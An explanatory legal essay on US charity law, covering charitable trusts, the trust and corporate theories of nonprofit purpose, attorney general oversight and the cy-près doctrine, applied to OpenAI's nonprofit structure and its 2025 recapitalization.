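# Charity Law, Cy-près and State Attorneys General as Guardians of AI Lab Missions

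## What is a charity in law, and how did OpenAI come to be one?

In law, a charity is a fund or organisation whose property serves a public purpose and has no private owner. In the United States, state law sets most of the rules on what a charity may do with its property, and the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, is mainly responsible for enforcing them. Section 501(c)(3) of the federal Internal Revenue Code also exempts organisations from tax if they meet a separate federal test of charitable purpose. Hospitals, universities, museums and grant-making foundations often take this form. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did too when its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. The nonprofit still controls the far larger business that later developed under it. How firmly the nonprofit's purpose binds that business depends on long-established charity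 law.

### Charitable purposes

English law had a list of charitable purposes by 1601, when Parliament passed the *Charitable Uses Act* to correct the misuse of property that donors had given to good causes. The Act's opening words list causes that include the relief of aged and poor people, the care of sick and maimed soldiers, schools and scholars, the repair of bridges and highways, and the education of orphans. American law uses six broader categories, which Lewis's *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts* lists as the relief of poverty, the advancement of education, the advancement of religion, the promotion of health, governmental or municipal purposes, and other purposes "beneficial to the community". The Vermont General Assembly's *Charitable purposes; enforcement* also names scientific purposes, while the Maine Legislature's *Charitable purposes; enforcement* does not. The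 difference is probably small in practice, since a research laboratory in Maine could still rely on education or on the open-ended last category.

A charitable trust must have a good purpose and also benefit what Lewis calls an indefinite class of persons. A fund to educate the orphans of a town is charitable because nobody can list in advance who they will be, but a fund to educate three named nephews is a private arrangement, however deserving they are.

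A charity need not serve the general public. Evelyn Brody points out in *Whose Public?* (2004), a study of how states police charities, that the public a charity serves is often a narrower, indefinite class chosen by its creators, funders and board. The state cannot choose it for them. Nor does a charity have to show that it does much good. Brody cites the Supreme Court justice Lewis Powell, who in 1983 found it impossible to believe that most of the more than 106,000 organisations then filing returns under section 501(c)(3) could prove they served the public interest. The threshold for becoming a charity is low, and the serious legal consequences come later, when someone wants to use the charity's property for something else.

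### Trusts, corporations and the missing owner

The charitable trust is the older of the two main legal forms a charity can take. A person called the settlor gives property to a trustee, who holds the legal title but must use the property for the settlor's charitable purpose. In *Musk v. Altman* (2026), a suit against OpenAI by its co-founder and early donor Elon Musk, the federal court applied the three elements that California courts look for: the settlor must properly show an intention to create a trust, there must be trust property, and the purpose must be charitable. Brody explains that a trustee cannot amend the terms of the trust unless the trust document allows it, so if the purpose becomes impossible to carry out, the trustee must ask a court to redirect the property under the doctrine of cy-près.

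Most American charities are nonprofit corporations instead. The founders file a certificate of incorporation (called the articles in California) with a state, which sets out the corporation's purpose, and a board of directors then runs it. A nonprofit corporation may earn large profits but may not distribute them to owners. OpenAI's founders incorporated in Delaware, which has no separate nonprofit statute. The Napa Legal Institute notes that a Delaware nonprofit therefore operates under the state's General Corporation Law, which also governs business corporations, and under its own certificate and bylaws. Some nonprofits have members, who may elect the board but do not own the corporation. Proskauer's *Recent Changes in Delaware Law Governing Not-for-Profit Corporations* (2011) describes 2010 amendments that made explicit that members of a not-for-profit corporation cannot take an equity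 interest in it.

In a trust, a trustee holds title to property for the benefit of other people or purposes. Brody writes that a corporation, by contrast, owns its assets outright. No one, including a founder who ran the charity alone, owns a charitable corporation the way shareholders own a business.

A Delaware case from April 2026 illustrates that even a charity's founder and sole director may have no ownership interest in it. Stephen Marks created a foundation in 2007 and was its only director until he died in 2022, which left it with no directors, officers or members. His widow, who represented his estate, apparently arranged for the foundation to give about $80,000 to other charities in August 2023. She later asked the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate and trust disputes, to backdate her election as director to cover those gifts. Wright (2026), the magistrate in *In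 the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc*, recommended refusing. Marks had never had any interest in the foundation's assets or profits, and his estate inherited no membership in it, so the statute did not allow his widow to ask for such relief. The attorney general took part in the case and did not object to her becoming director, but did object to the earlier date.

A charity has no shareholders or other owners to hold the people who run it to account. Shareholders who think a company's directors have betrayed them can vote the directors out or sue, and the named beneficiary of a private trust can take the trustee to court. But a class of charitable beneficiaries, such as the orphans of a town, has no lawyer to represent it and no property right to sue on.

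### Why the attorney general speaks for the public

English law made the king responsible for protecting charities. Chan, in *The Role of the Attorney General in Charity Proceedings in Canada*, traces the practice to the Crown's duty to defend subjects who could not defend themselves, a role lawyers call *parens patriae*, parent of the country. The king could not appear in his own courts, so his attorney general appeared for him. The reasoning was that a charitable purpose cannot sue and no private person had the right to sue for it. There was also a concern that if everyone with an interest in a charity could have a lawyer at the charity's expense, the costs would use up the fund.

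The American states adopted this arrangement after some hesitation. In 1819 the U.S. Supreme Court decided a case over the will of Silas Hart, a Virginian. It held that courts could uphold a charitable gift too vague for any beneficiary to claim only if they had the English statute of 1601 to rely on. Historians then found that charitable trusts were centuries older than the statute. The Court accepted their evidence in *Vidal v. Girard's Executors* in 1844, as Gift Planning History's *The 1000-Year History of Charitable Trusts* (2022) recounts.

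The Supreme Court of Delaware explained the attorney general's role in *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952). A corporation that administered a charitable trust had contracted to sell some of its land, and the court had to decide whether the corporation had the power to sell. The only parties were the seller and the buyers. The judges themselves raised the attorney general's absence, and refused to go further until the attorney general had joined the case and had a chance to be heard. They reasoned that both sides presumably wanted the sale to stand, so nobody in the courtroom had a motive to argue for the public.

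Attorneys general now have broad but limited power over charities. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that writes influential summaries of the law, has drafted one on charities, and The ALI Adviser has published the section on attorneys general. According to that section, they may investigate, obtain documents, issue subpoenas and sue to protect charitable assets, and they must receive notice of any court proceeding that affects those assets. Their authority covers both trusts and corporations. But they may not replace the board's judgment with their own on matters within the board's discretion. Their formal power is to bring a case before a judge. They act for the public, but the government does not own the charity's assets.

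### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2025

The four founders whom the court named in *Musk v. Altman* (Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said the founders had believed a public charity would be the most effective vehicle for ensuring that AGI benefited everyone.

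OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Its certificate of incorporation is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California's Registry of Charitable Trusts because it worked and held assets in California. The attorneys general of both states therefore have some authority over OpenAI. The corporation's specific purpose, under the certificate, is to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The certificate also provides that the technology "will benefit the public", that the corporation will seek to open-source it "when applicable", and that the corporation is not organised "for the private gain of any person".

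Other clauses put the general rules about charities into effect:

- The corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and no part of its income or assets may go to the benefit of a director, an officer or any other private person.
- If the corporation dissolves, whatever remains after its debts must go to another tax-exempt nonprofit or to a government for a public purpose.
- There is no stock. The certificate rules out members too, although the bylaws make the serving directors the members. Either way the board chooses its own successors, and no outsider has a vote.

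The federal tax exemption followed in November 2016. OpenAI indicated in its application that it did not plan any joint ventures with for-profit organisations, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

OpenAI's founders had worried since 2017 that AGI would take more capital than donors would give. An open letter from Not for Private Gain (2025), a coalition of lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, puts donations at $130.5 million. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, into which the nonprofit moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. The first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability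 Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs one of the investment vehicles, warns investors that the duty to OpenAI's mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the company may never make one.

OpenAI also rewrote its purpose. The 2015 certificate refers to "the public", but since an amendment in April 2020 the purpose has been "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Not for Private Gain quotes this wording, which most people now know as OpenAI's mission. OpenAI had already described its goal in its California registration as benefiting "humanity as a whole", but the amendment changed the legal text from a purpose about funding and distributing a technology to one about how the arrival of AGI turns out for everyone. The new purpose is a much larger promise and is harder to measure.

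In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Under this first plan, the business would have become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. OpenAI announced that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have held shares in the PBC and pursued charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and coordinated it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI gave up the plan in 2025 after both attorneys general had pressed the company.

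The recapitalization that replaced it took effect on 28 October 2025. The business still became a PBC, OpenAI Group PBC, but the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Its special Class N shares let its board appoint and remove the PBC's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the two bodies have the same mission, and the Foundation's ordinary stake is 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. The caps on investors' returns are gone, and all stockholders now share proportionally in any rise in value.

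Jennings announced the same day that she would not object. Her announcement, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), states that under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit entities, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Bonta's agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is dated the day before and focuses more on California. It refers to the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries" and to charitable assets in California that "benefit the People of California".

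No class of beneficiaries could be larger than Jennings's, or less able to act for itself. It includes OpenAI's shareholders, its competitors, and billions of people who will never vote in Delaware and disagree about what would benefit them. Can one state's elected official, using powers developed to oversee almshouses and schools, hold a company of this size to a promise made to everyone?

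## How tightly is a nonprofit corporation bound to its stated purpose?

An attorney general can hold a charity only to what its stated purpose legally requires, and American courts disagree about how much it requires of a charitable corporation. Some follow a trust theory, treating the certificate of incorporation as a declaration of trust over everything the corporation owns, so a board that wants to use the property for something else must first ask a court. Others follow a corporate theory, under which the corporation owns its property outright and the board may amend the purpose much as it may amend the rest of the certificate. Judges then ask whether the directors met their duties of care and loyalty under corporate law. California's courts have followed the trust theory, while Delaware's have followed the corporate theory. Either theory could matter to OpenAI, which answers to the attorneys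 general of both states.

### California's trust theory

California's leading case was a dispute over property tax. Pacific Home, a nonprofit corporation, ran a Methodist home for the elderly in Los Angeles. California exempted a charity's property from tax only if the charity had "irrevocably dedicated" it to certain purposes. The tax authorities argued that Pacific Home had not done so, because if it dissolved, its assets would go to a Methodist conference whose purposes included social and educational work, which did not qualify for the exemption.

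In *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), a tax case, the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the home on grounds that apply well beyond tax. Pacific Home's articles limited it to charitable purposes. The court held that a corporation that accepts property under such articles holds it in a charitable trust for those purposes, as if each donor had written the trust into the gift. The authorities objected that the home could amend its articles. The court answered that an amendment would free only property the home acquired afterwards, and that the attorney general would have a duty to sue if the home diverted anything it already held.

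That decision was about property leaving charity altogether. It was less clear whether a board could exchange one charitable purpose for another. The California Court of Appeal considered a sympathetic attempt to do this in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). Queen of Angels, a Catholic hospital in Los Angeles that opened in 1927, was in financial difficulty by the time its board leased it to a commercial operator in 1971. The lease ran for 25 years at a minimum rent of $800,000 a year, rising to $1 million. The board meant to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor people in east and south central Los Angeles.

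Nobody disputed that the clinics were a good cause, but the court ruled against the board because the corporation's primary purpose was to operate a hospital. It could run clinics as well, but it could not give up the hospital and keep the assets. The judges relied on a 1964 decision about a college of osteopathic medicine whose trustees had decided to teach mainstream medicine instead. They said the issue in both cases was whether the articles authorised the new purpose, not whether it was as good as the old one or better.

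The judges first looked for the corporation's primary purpose in its articles. Its name described a hospital, many clauses assumed one, and none mentioned clinics. The judges then considered how the corporation had acted. It had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, raised money from the public for it, and told the state tax board that it was in the "business of running a hospital". The court held that such statements bound the corporation further.

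The same board had also agreed to pay a pension to every elderly sister in the Franciscan order that staffed the hospital, including sisters who had never worked there. The agreement settled the order's claim to $16 million for past services. The court found no reasonable basis for the claim and struck the agreement down. It could decide this issue without a theory about primary purposes, because the charity had agreed to pay people it owed nothing.

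### Delaware's corporate theory

Delaware's main case came out of a family quarrel. A dime-store magnate set up the F.M. Kirby Foundation as a charitable corporation in 1931, and by 1985 his four grandchildren were its directors. All four owned large blocks of stock in Alleghany, and one of them, Fred Kirby, chaired it. The foundation also held 15 percent of Alleghany, and federal tax law was forcing it to sell most of that stake. The directors swapped the foundation's 1.1 million Alleghany shares for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Delaware's attorney general challenged the swap and asked the court to judge the directors by trust law, which almost entirely forbids trustees to deal with the trust in their own interest.

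In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hold a charitable corporation to the strict rules of trust law. It reasoned that a founder who creates a trust chooses those rules, while a founder who creates a corporation makes a gift "outright to the corporation" and chooses more flexible ones, and that courts should respect the choice. The court therefore reviewed the foundation's swap much as it would a deal between a business and its own directors, with the attorney general in the shareholders' place. The directors had to show that both the bargaining and the price were entirely fair. They succeeded, largely because the foundation had received the market price when any other buyer would have demanded a discount.

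*Oberly* binds a charity to its purpose more tightly than business law binds a company to its own. The people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's powers, and according to a footnote, approval by independent directors would not make it valid. If an action poses no such threat, a court will not second-guess the wisdom of the board's decision.

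*Oberly* did not involve a change of purpose, however. The Kirby Foundation existed for religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes, which allow almost anything a charity might want to do, and nobody wanted to amend them. The judges relied on the Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* and the appeal that followed, which concerned a foundation's grant of 55 percent of its assets to a similar foundation. Neither case settles what happens to existing assets when the board of a Delaware charity rewrites its purpose. Applying *Oberly* to an amendment would also be circular, because a board that amends the certificate changes the goals against which a court would measure a threat. An attorney general could perhaps argue that the amendment was itself the threat, but *Oberly* gives no example of how a court would treat that argument.

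### Restricted gifts and general funds

Both theories treat restricted gifts the same way. If a donor gives a university money for cancer research, the university cannot spend it on a stadium, even if the board amends the certificate. Washington State Legislature's *Power to modify purposes* (2021), which states the corporate theory clearly, lets a charity amend its purposes only if it also honours the restrictions on gifts it already holds or has them properly modified.

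The disagreement is over general funds, which consist of a charity's fees, its investment growth and gifts that came with no instructions. Under the trust theory, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine* describes it, gifts that a charity received before an amendment may serve only the original purposes, even if the donors imposed no restriction. The Minnesota Legislature's *2023 Minnesota Statutes* contain a version of this rule, restricting a corporation's assets, including its fees from services, to the purposes for which it received them. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reached a similar conclusion for charitable foundations in *Alco Gravure, Inc. v. Knapp Foundation*, holding that a foundation could not use an amendment to avoid the court procedure for redirecting money that donors had already given.

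Under the trust theory, a charity can end up with two sets of assets, each held for a different purpose. Montgomery (2021), a lawyer for a hospital charity in Riverside, California, told the state's Department of Justice how the charity had amended its articles to meet the attorney general's conditions on assets dating from before a 1997 transaction. The charity's lawyers were still dealing with the distinction nearly 25 years after that transaction.

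The American Law Institute has been closer to the corporate theory. *Let Charitable Directors Direct* (Katz 2005) reports that a 2003 draft, which Brody wrote as co-reporter, would have let a charity use its unrestricted assets for a new purpose even if it had received them before the change. A 2009 draft, quoted in Eason (2014), required special legal procedures before a charity could depart from the terms of charitable trusts, restricted gifts and conditional gifts, but did not list unrestricted gifts to a corporation. The final *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* appeared in 2021 and aims at a single body of law for charities whatever their legal form, as the American Law Institute's *Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* explains. It covers changes of purpose and restrictions on assets in different chapters, which fits the drafts' separate treatment of the two.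 Courts often find a Restatement persuasive, but courts in Delaware and California don't have to follow it.

The March of Dimes is the usual example of why a board might need this freedom. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, and it paid for the research behind Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. The vaccine's success left the foundation with staff and a national network of volunteers, but a disappearing disease. In 1958 its leaders changed its focus to birth defects. On the corporate theory, the decision was theirs to make. On a strict trust theory, money given before 1958 would still have had to be spent on fighting polio. Most people would probably say the board chose well. But this is an easy case for the corporate theory, because the old purpose was nearly complete and the new one was close to it. Katz distinguishes the philanthropists who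 create and fund charities from the "philanthropoids" who run them, and cases are harder when the people in charge have simply come to want something different.

### How OpenAI's purpose changed

When OpenAI's board rewrote the main purpose in April 2020, it also changed the sentence about open source:

| | Certificate of 2015 | Certificate since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To fund research, development and distribution of AI technology | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
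| Openness | Will seek to open-source technology for the public benefit "when applicable" | Will seek to distribute technology for the public benefit "when applicable" |
| Private gain | Not organised for any person's private gain | The same |

The board could do this by its own vote because OpenAI has no outside members and Delaware does not require a court or the attorney general to approve such an amendment. Lawyers Alliance's *Changing the Purposes Clause* notes that Delaware gives nonprofits substantially more flexibility here than New York does. OpenAI kept the new wording in the 2025 recapitalization. Under the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed, the nonprofit's mission remains the one then stated in its certificate.

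Under the corporate theory, only the present wording counts, apart from any restricted gifts. Under the trust theory, the 2015 wording still governs whatever the nonprofit acquired before April 2020. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in May 2025 that the nonprofit had received an equity stake in the subsidiary in exchange for the assets it transferred in 2019, at a fair value set by an independent appraisal. The terms of a trust ordinarily apply to whatever the trustee receives in exchange for trust property, so much of the Foundation's stake might still be bound by the old purpose, including the sentence about open source. That sentence may have little effect, because a promise to "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable" lets the board decide when it applies, although a board that never seriously considered the matter would be in a weaker position.

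No court has had to choose between the theories for OpenAI's assets as a whole. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California to apply the trust theory, arguing that all of a California charity's assets are dedicated to charity. OpenAI's lawyers did not contest the theory directly, but replied that even if it was correct, the nonprofit's main assets were its shares in the business, which nobody had diverted to a private purpose. They declined to argue about whether California or Delaware law should apply. The California memorandum does not clearly settle that question, although it describes the board's duties to the mission as duties under Delaware law.

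Donors can also try to show that they attached conditions to their gifts. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Elon Musk's suit, applied the usual rule that a gift creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. The order left open whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts.

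### The missing word "safely"

In The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, published in February 2026, the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim pointed out that OpenAI had deleted the word "safely" from its mission statement. The report describes the tax returns accurately. OpenAI's 2023 federal return gave its mission as building general-purpose AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 return omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and instead uses the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

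The certificate did not change at that point. Its main purpose has had the shorter wording since 2020. The 2015 purpose clause did not mention safety, even though the founders had agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Further down, the present clause allows the corporation to support efforts to distribute the technology safely, but does not make this a condition of everything else OpenAI does. So the new tax return brought OpenAI's public description into line with a legal text that had been in force for more than four years.

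A mission statement on a website or in promotional material does not bind a nonprofit, as Lawyers Alliance points out, and the board can usually change one by majority vote. A tax return deserves a little more weight because an officer signs it under penalty of perjury and the public can read it. It cannot amend a certificate, but it can serve as evidence of what the purpose means. California and Delaware may differ again in how they treat such evidence. The court in *Queen of Angels* treated statements to tax authorities as further binding the hospital to its purpose. In *Oberly*, the Delaware court gave no legal effect to a letter from a past leader of the foundation about who should run it, because the certificate was not ambiguous on that point.

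A California court could therefore consider years of OpenAI's tax returns that referred to safe AI, along with its registration with the state. In that registration, as quoted by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, OpenAI promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The earlier filings remain on record, and donors may have relied on them, but OpenAI dropped the words in 2024, which makes it harder to argue that it still describes itself that way.

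### What can so broad a purpose forbid?

A judge can tell a hospital from a clinic much more easily than an AI company that benefits humanity from one that does not. The mission is so broad that OpenAI's lawyers, in a 2025 letter, could present the for-profit subsidiary, the partnership with Microsoft, equity for employees and free access to ChatGPT all as service to it. Their underlying argument is that OpenAI can only steer AGI if it stays at the frontier, which takes enormous amounts of money and the best engineers. The argument has some merit, since a laboratory that cannot afford to train advanced models will have little influence over them. But it could justify almost any profitable decision, because the profit helps to pay for the next model. A court that defers to the board on whether its decisions are wise would rarely find a reason to interfere with a product launch, a price or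 a decision to keep a model's weights secret.

The clause has more force against a board that stops trying to influence AGI at all. OpenAI's first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, closely resembled what the board of Queen of Angels attempted. In both, a commercial operator would run the institution while the charity used the income for other good works. Not For Private Gain made the equivalent argument under Delaware law, telling the attorneys general that giving up control would be a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose and so *ultra vires*. OpenAI dropped the plan before any court could rule on the argument.

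The 2020 wording, although broader than the 2015 wording, may forbid more here. A nonprofit whose purpose was to "provide funding" for AI research could plausibly have become a grant-maker in that field and left the business to others. It is harder to see how a charity could "ensure" anything about AGI as a minority shareholder with no control. OpenAI could have answered that a very rich foundation has other ways to influence how AGI turns out, and a Delaware judge might have accepted that.

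The clause against private gain is easier to enforce than either version of the purpose. Courts have long examined who received a charity's money, whether the people approving a deal stood to profit from it, and what price an independent buyer would have paid. In *Oberly*, the directors' conflict of interest was enough to put the burden of proof on them. An attorney general who challenged the release of a dangerous model would not have that advantage, and would probably have to prove that the model threatened humanity, against a board that could call its own experts.

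## When may a court change a charity's purpose?

A board cannot free property from a trust or a donor's restriction by amending the charity's certificate. It has to ask a court, usually to apply cy-près (short for the Norman French *cy pres comme possible*, "as near as possible"). Cy-près lets the court redirect charitable property to a purpose close to one that has failed. In states that follow the trust theory, a charitable corporation may need the same permission to redirect its general funds.

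Courts need some power to change a charity's purpose because charitable trusts can last forever. A fund to cure a disease may still hold money after the disease is gone, and few donors leave instructions for that. Without cy-près, the money would go to the donor's heirs, who may be several generations removed by then.

### The Crown's power and the courts' power

English lawyers used the name cy-près for two different powers, one of which belonged to the Crown. If a gift was charitable but illegal, or went to "charity" in general with no trustee and no stated use, the Crown could choose where the money went. *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* (Lopez, 2009), a history and critique of the doctrine, retells the most notorious example, *Da Costa v. De Pas* (1754). A Jewish donor had left £1,200 for a room where Jews could study their religion, a purpose English law did not then allow. The Crown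 spent the money on a preacher and Christian teaching for the children at a hospital.

The other power belonged to the Court of Chancery, which supervised trusts and worked from the donor's intentions. When a trust with a stated purpose could no longer be carried out, the judges sent the case to an official called a master, who drew up a scheme for the nearest workable use. Elizabeth I had founded a hospital for forty lepers. By the time leprosy had almost vanished from England, the hospital had three members left. Chancery gave the hospital's revenues to a general infirmary, which had to give preference to any leper who applied.

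American judges remembered cases like *Da Costa*, and in 1832 Pennsylvania's highest court described cy-près as "grossly revolting to the public sense of justice". According to Lopez, courts in fifteen states had considered the doctrine by 1860, and ten of them had rejected it. Many had confused the royal power with the judicial one. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts distinguished the two in *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867), usually cited as *Jackson v. Phillips*. It held that American judges had only the judicial power, and that the legislature had inherited the king's power, if anyone had. Other states accepted cy-près slowly, and twenty-seven jurisdictions first applied it after 1900.

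### The classic test

The American Law Institute stated the judicial power in its first *Restatement of Trusts* in 1935 and repeated the wording in 1959. Together with the older cases, it gives a test with four steps:

1. The gift must be valid and charitable. Cy-près cannot rescue a private arrangement.
2. The particular purpose must be impossible, impracticable or illegal to carry out. While a court can still follow the donor's directions, it may not change them for reasons of "policy or convenience", as the Massachusetts judges put it.
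3. The donor must have had a general charitable intent, meaning a wish to help some cause broader than the particular project. If the donor cared only about the project, the trust fails and the property usually returns to the heirs.
4. The new purpose must be as near as possible to the old one. The Restatements were already a little looser here, and accepted any purpose within the donor's general intent.

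The court in *Jackson v. Phillips* worked through all four for a set of gifts. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861. His will gave $10,000 to trustees, including William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, for books, newspapers and speeches that would "create a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". It gave them another $2,000 to benefit fugitive slaves. A third gift, of $5,000, was to secure laws granting women the vote and equal civil rights. Some of his heirs challenged all three gifts, and while the judges were considering the case, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

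The women's rights gift failed because the court held that a trust to change the law is not a charity. The anti-slavery gifts were valid, but the heirs argued that abolition had fulfilled their purpose. They said Jackson had wanted to free slaves, not to feed or educate them. The court read the will more broadly. It described the main fund's immediate purpose as the moral education of the people and its ultimate purpose as improving the condition of Black Americans, and found neither complete. It also noted that Jackson had hoped his anti-slavery trustees would become a permanent organisation, whereas he had meant the women's rights trust to last only until women had equal rights.

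The trustees disagreed about what the substitute purpose should be. Four of the seven wanted to give part of the money to the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper with a circulation of at most 3,000, and part to a society that ran schools for freed slaves in the South. The other three wanted all of it to go to the schools. The master sided with the three because he considered educating freed slaves the closest purpose to emancipating them. The court approved, and directed the remaining $1,049.90 of the fugitives' fund to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery. The trustees were still arguing two years later in *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869), where four of them thought no more than $5,000 should go to the schools.

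Most people would probably find this result sensible, but much depended on how broadly the judges chose to describe Jackson's purpose. If "ending slavery" can be described as "moral education", a judge who wants to find a general intent can find one in almost any gift.

### When the donor wanted only one thing

A century later the Georgia courts took the opposite approach. In his 1911 will, Augustus Bacon, a U.S. senator, left land to the city of Macon for a whites-only park called Baconsfield. The city kept the park segregated for years, then began to admit Black residents. Members of the park's board sued to replace the city as trustee, and in 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court held that nobody could run the park on a segregated basis, which made Bacon's purpose illegal. Black residents of Macon and Georgia's attorney general asked the state courts to remove the racial restriction and keep the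 park open to everyone.

The courts refused to change the trust's terms. Bacon had written that the two races should be "forever separate" and that the land should never serve any other use. The judges concluded that he had no general intent to give Macon a park and would have let the trust fail rather than integrate the park, so the land went to his heirs.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result by five votes to two in *Evans v. Abney* (1970). Justice Hugo Black reasoned that Georgia had applied neutral rules about wills, and that losing trusts like this one was "part of the price we pay" for letting the dead control their property. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that letting both races share the land came closer to Bacon's wishes than giving it to his heirs. Even if the heirs took the land, a theatre or restaurant built there could not lawfully keep out Black customers. Justice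 William Brennan, also dissenting, noted that Macon had spent about $46,000 of public money to buy out earlier interests in the land, and that federal relief workers had turned a wilderness into a park.

Douglas's argument shows a weakness in the test. Once a segregated park was illegal, no outcome could give Bacon what he wanted, so the court had to guess whether a man who had died decades earlier would have preferred an integrated park or no park. Bacon's will gave the Georgia judges unusually strong evidence, but in most cases a court would have much less.

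### The Buck Trust and the limits of "impracticable"

The dispute over Beryl Buck's trust was about whether its purpose had failed at all, since nobody doubted her general charitable intent. Buck lived in Marin County, just north of San Francisco, and died in 1975. Her will left most of her estate for the needy of Marin and for "other non-profit charitable, religious or educational purposes in that county". The main asset was stock in a small oil company, which Dale (1987), in *The Buck Trust*, values at about $11.7 million for tax purposes. Shell bought the company in 1979, which made the shares worth $253 million, and by early 1987 the trust had grown to about $450 million.

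Marin was then the second-wealthiest county in the country. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, also served four other Bay Area counties, where many more poor people lived. The foundation wrote in *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* that Marin had 7 percent of the Bay Area's population but was receiving three times as much in grants as all the other counties combined. In 1984 the foundation asked a court for permission to spend some of the money outside Marin. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Legal Battle Intensifies Over Marin Charity Trust*, it argued that Buck would never have limited her gift to an affluent county if she had known how large the gift would become. Other Bay Area nonprofits supported the foundation. Marin County, several Marin charities and California's attorney general opposed it.

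Spending the money in Marin was plainly neither illegal nor impossible, so the foundation had to show that it was impracticable. Its own records did not support that claim. According to a 1979 legal memorandum, no American court had yet applied cy-près as liberally as the foundation would need. In January 1983 the foundation's director wrote that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the trust's income and would do so for at least five years. A consultant the foundation hired later that year thought no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs. The foundation had also known what the stock was worth when it accepted the trust.

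Judge Homer Thompson refused to admit evidence that other counties had greater needs, and the foundation gave up in the summer of 1986. Under the settlement, it handed the trust to a new body in Marin and received more than $6 million for legal fees and "transition" costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust*. In his written decision that August, Thompson held that a trust does not become impracticable because its money would do more good somewhere else. The new body, the Marin Community Foundation, opened in January 1987, according to its *Our History*.

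Lawyers still cite the case because of that sentence, although Dale argues that the case's legal importance has been exaggerated. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the foundation never appealed, even though its best hope had always been to persuade a higher court to change the law. The county limit was also looser than it looked. Dale points out that the will restricted where the money could be spent but not who could benefit, and the trust later helped to build a research institute on ageing in Marin whose work is useful far beyond the county.

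### What the uniform acts changed

The Uniform Law Commission drafts model statutes that states may adopt. It completed the Uniform Trust Code in 2000, coordinating it with the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* (2003). More than thirty states have adopted the code, though California and Delaware have not. Section 413 of the code and section 67 of the Restatement both loosen the classic test.

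Both the code and the Restatement add waste as a ground for cy-près. Under section 413 of the code, a court may act if a purpose "becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful". The code does not define "wasteful", but Lopez cites an account that the drafters were thinking of a trust that has grown larger than its purpose requires. The Restatement's wording supports this reading, because it permits cy-près "to the extent" that applying all of the property to the purpose would be wasteful. On this reading, a court could leave enough money for the original purpose and redirect the surplus. The San Francisco Foundation would have had a better argument under these rules than it had in 1986, but it would still have needed to show that Marin had more money than it could usefully spend, and the foundation's own director had written the opposite.

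The drafters also reversed the burden of proof on the donor's intent. The person asking for cy-près used to have to prove that the donor had a general charitable intent. Section 413 does not mention this requirement, and under the official comment courts should presume that intent. Anyone who wants the trust to fail must now show that the donor cared only about the particular project. According to the comment, most donors would rather see their money go to another charity than back to their heirs. Under Section 413, a clause that sends the property to private people if the charity fails overrides cy-près only if the property returns to a living donor or the trust is less than 21 years old.

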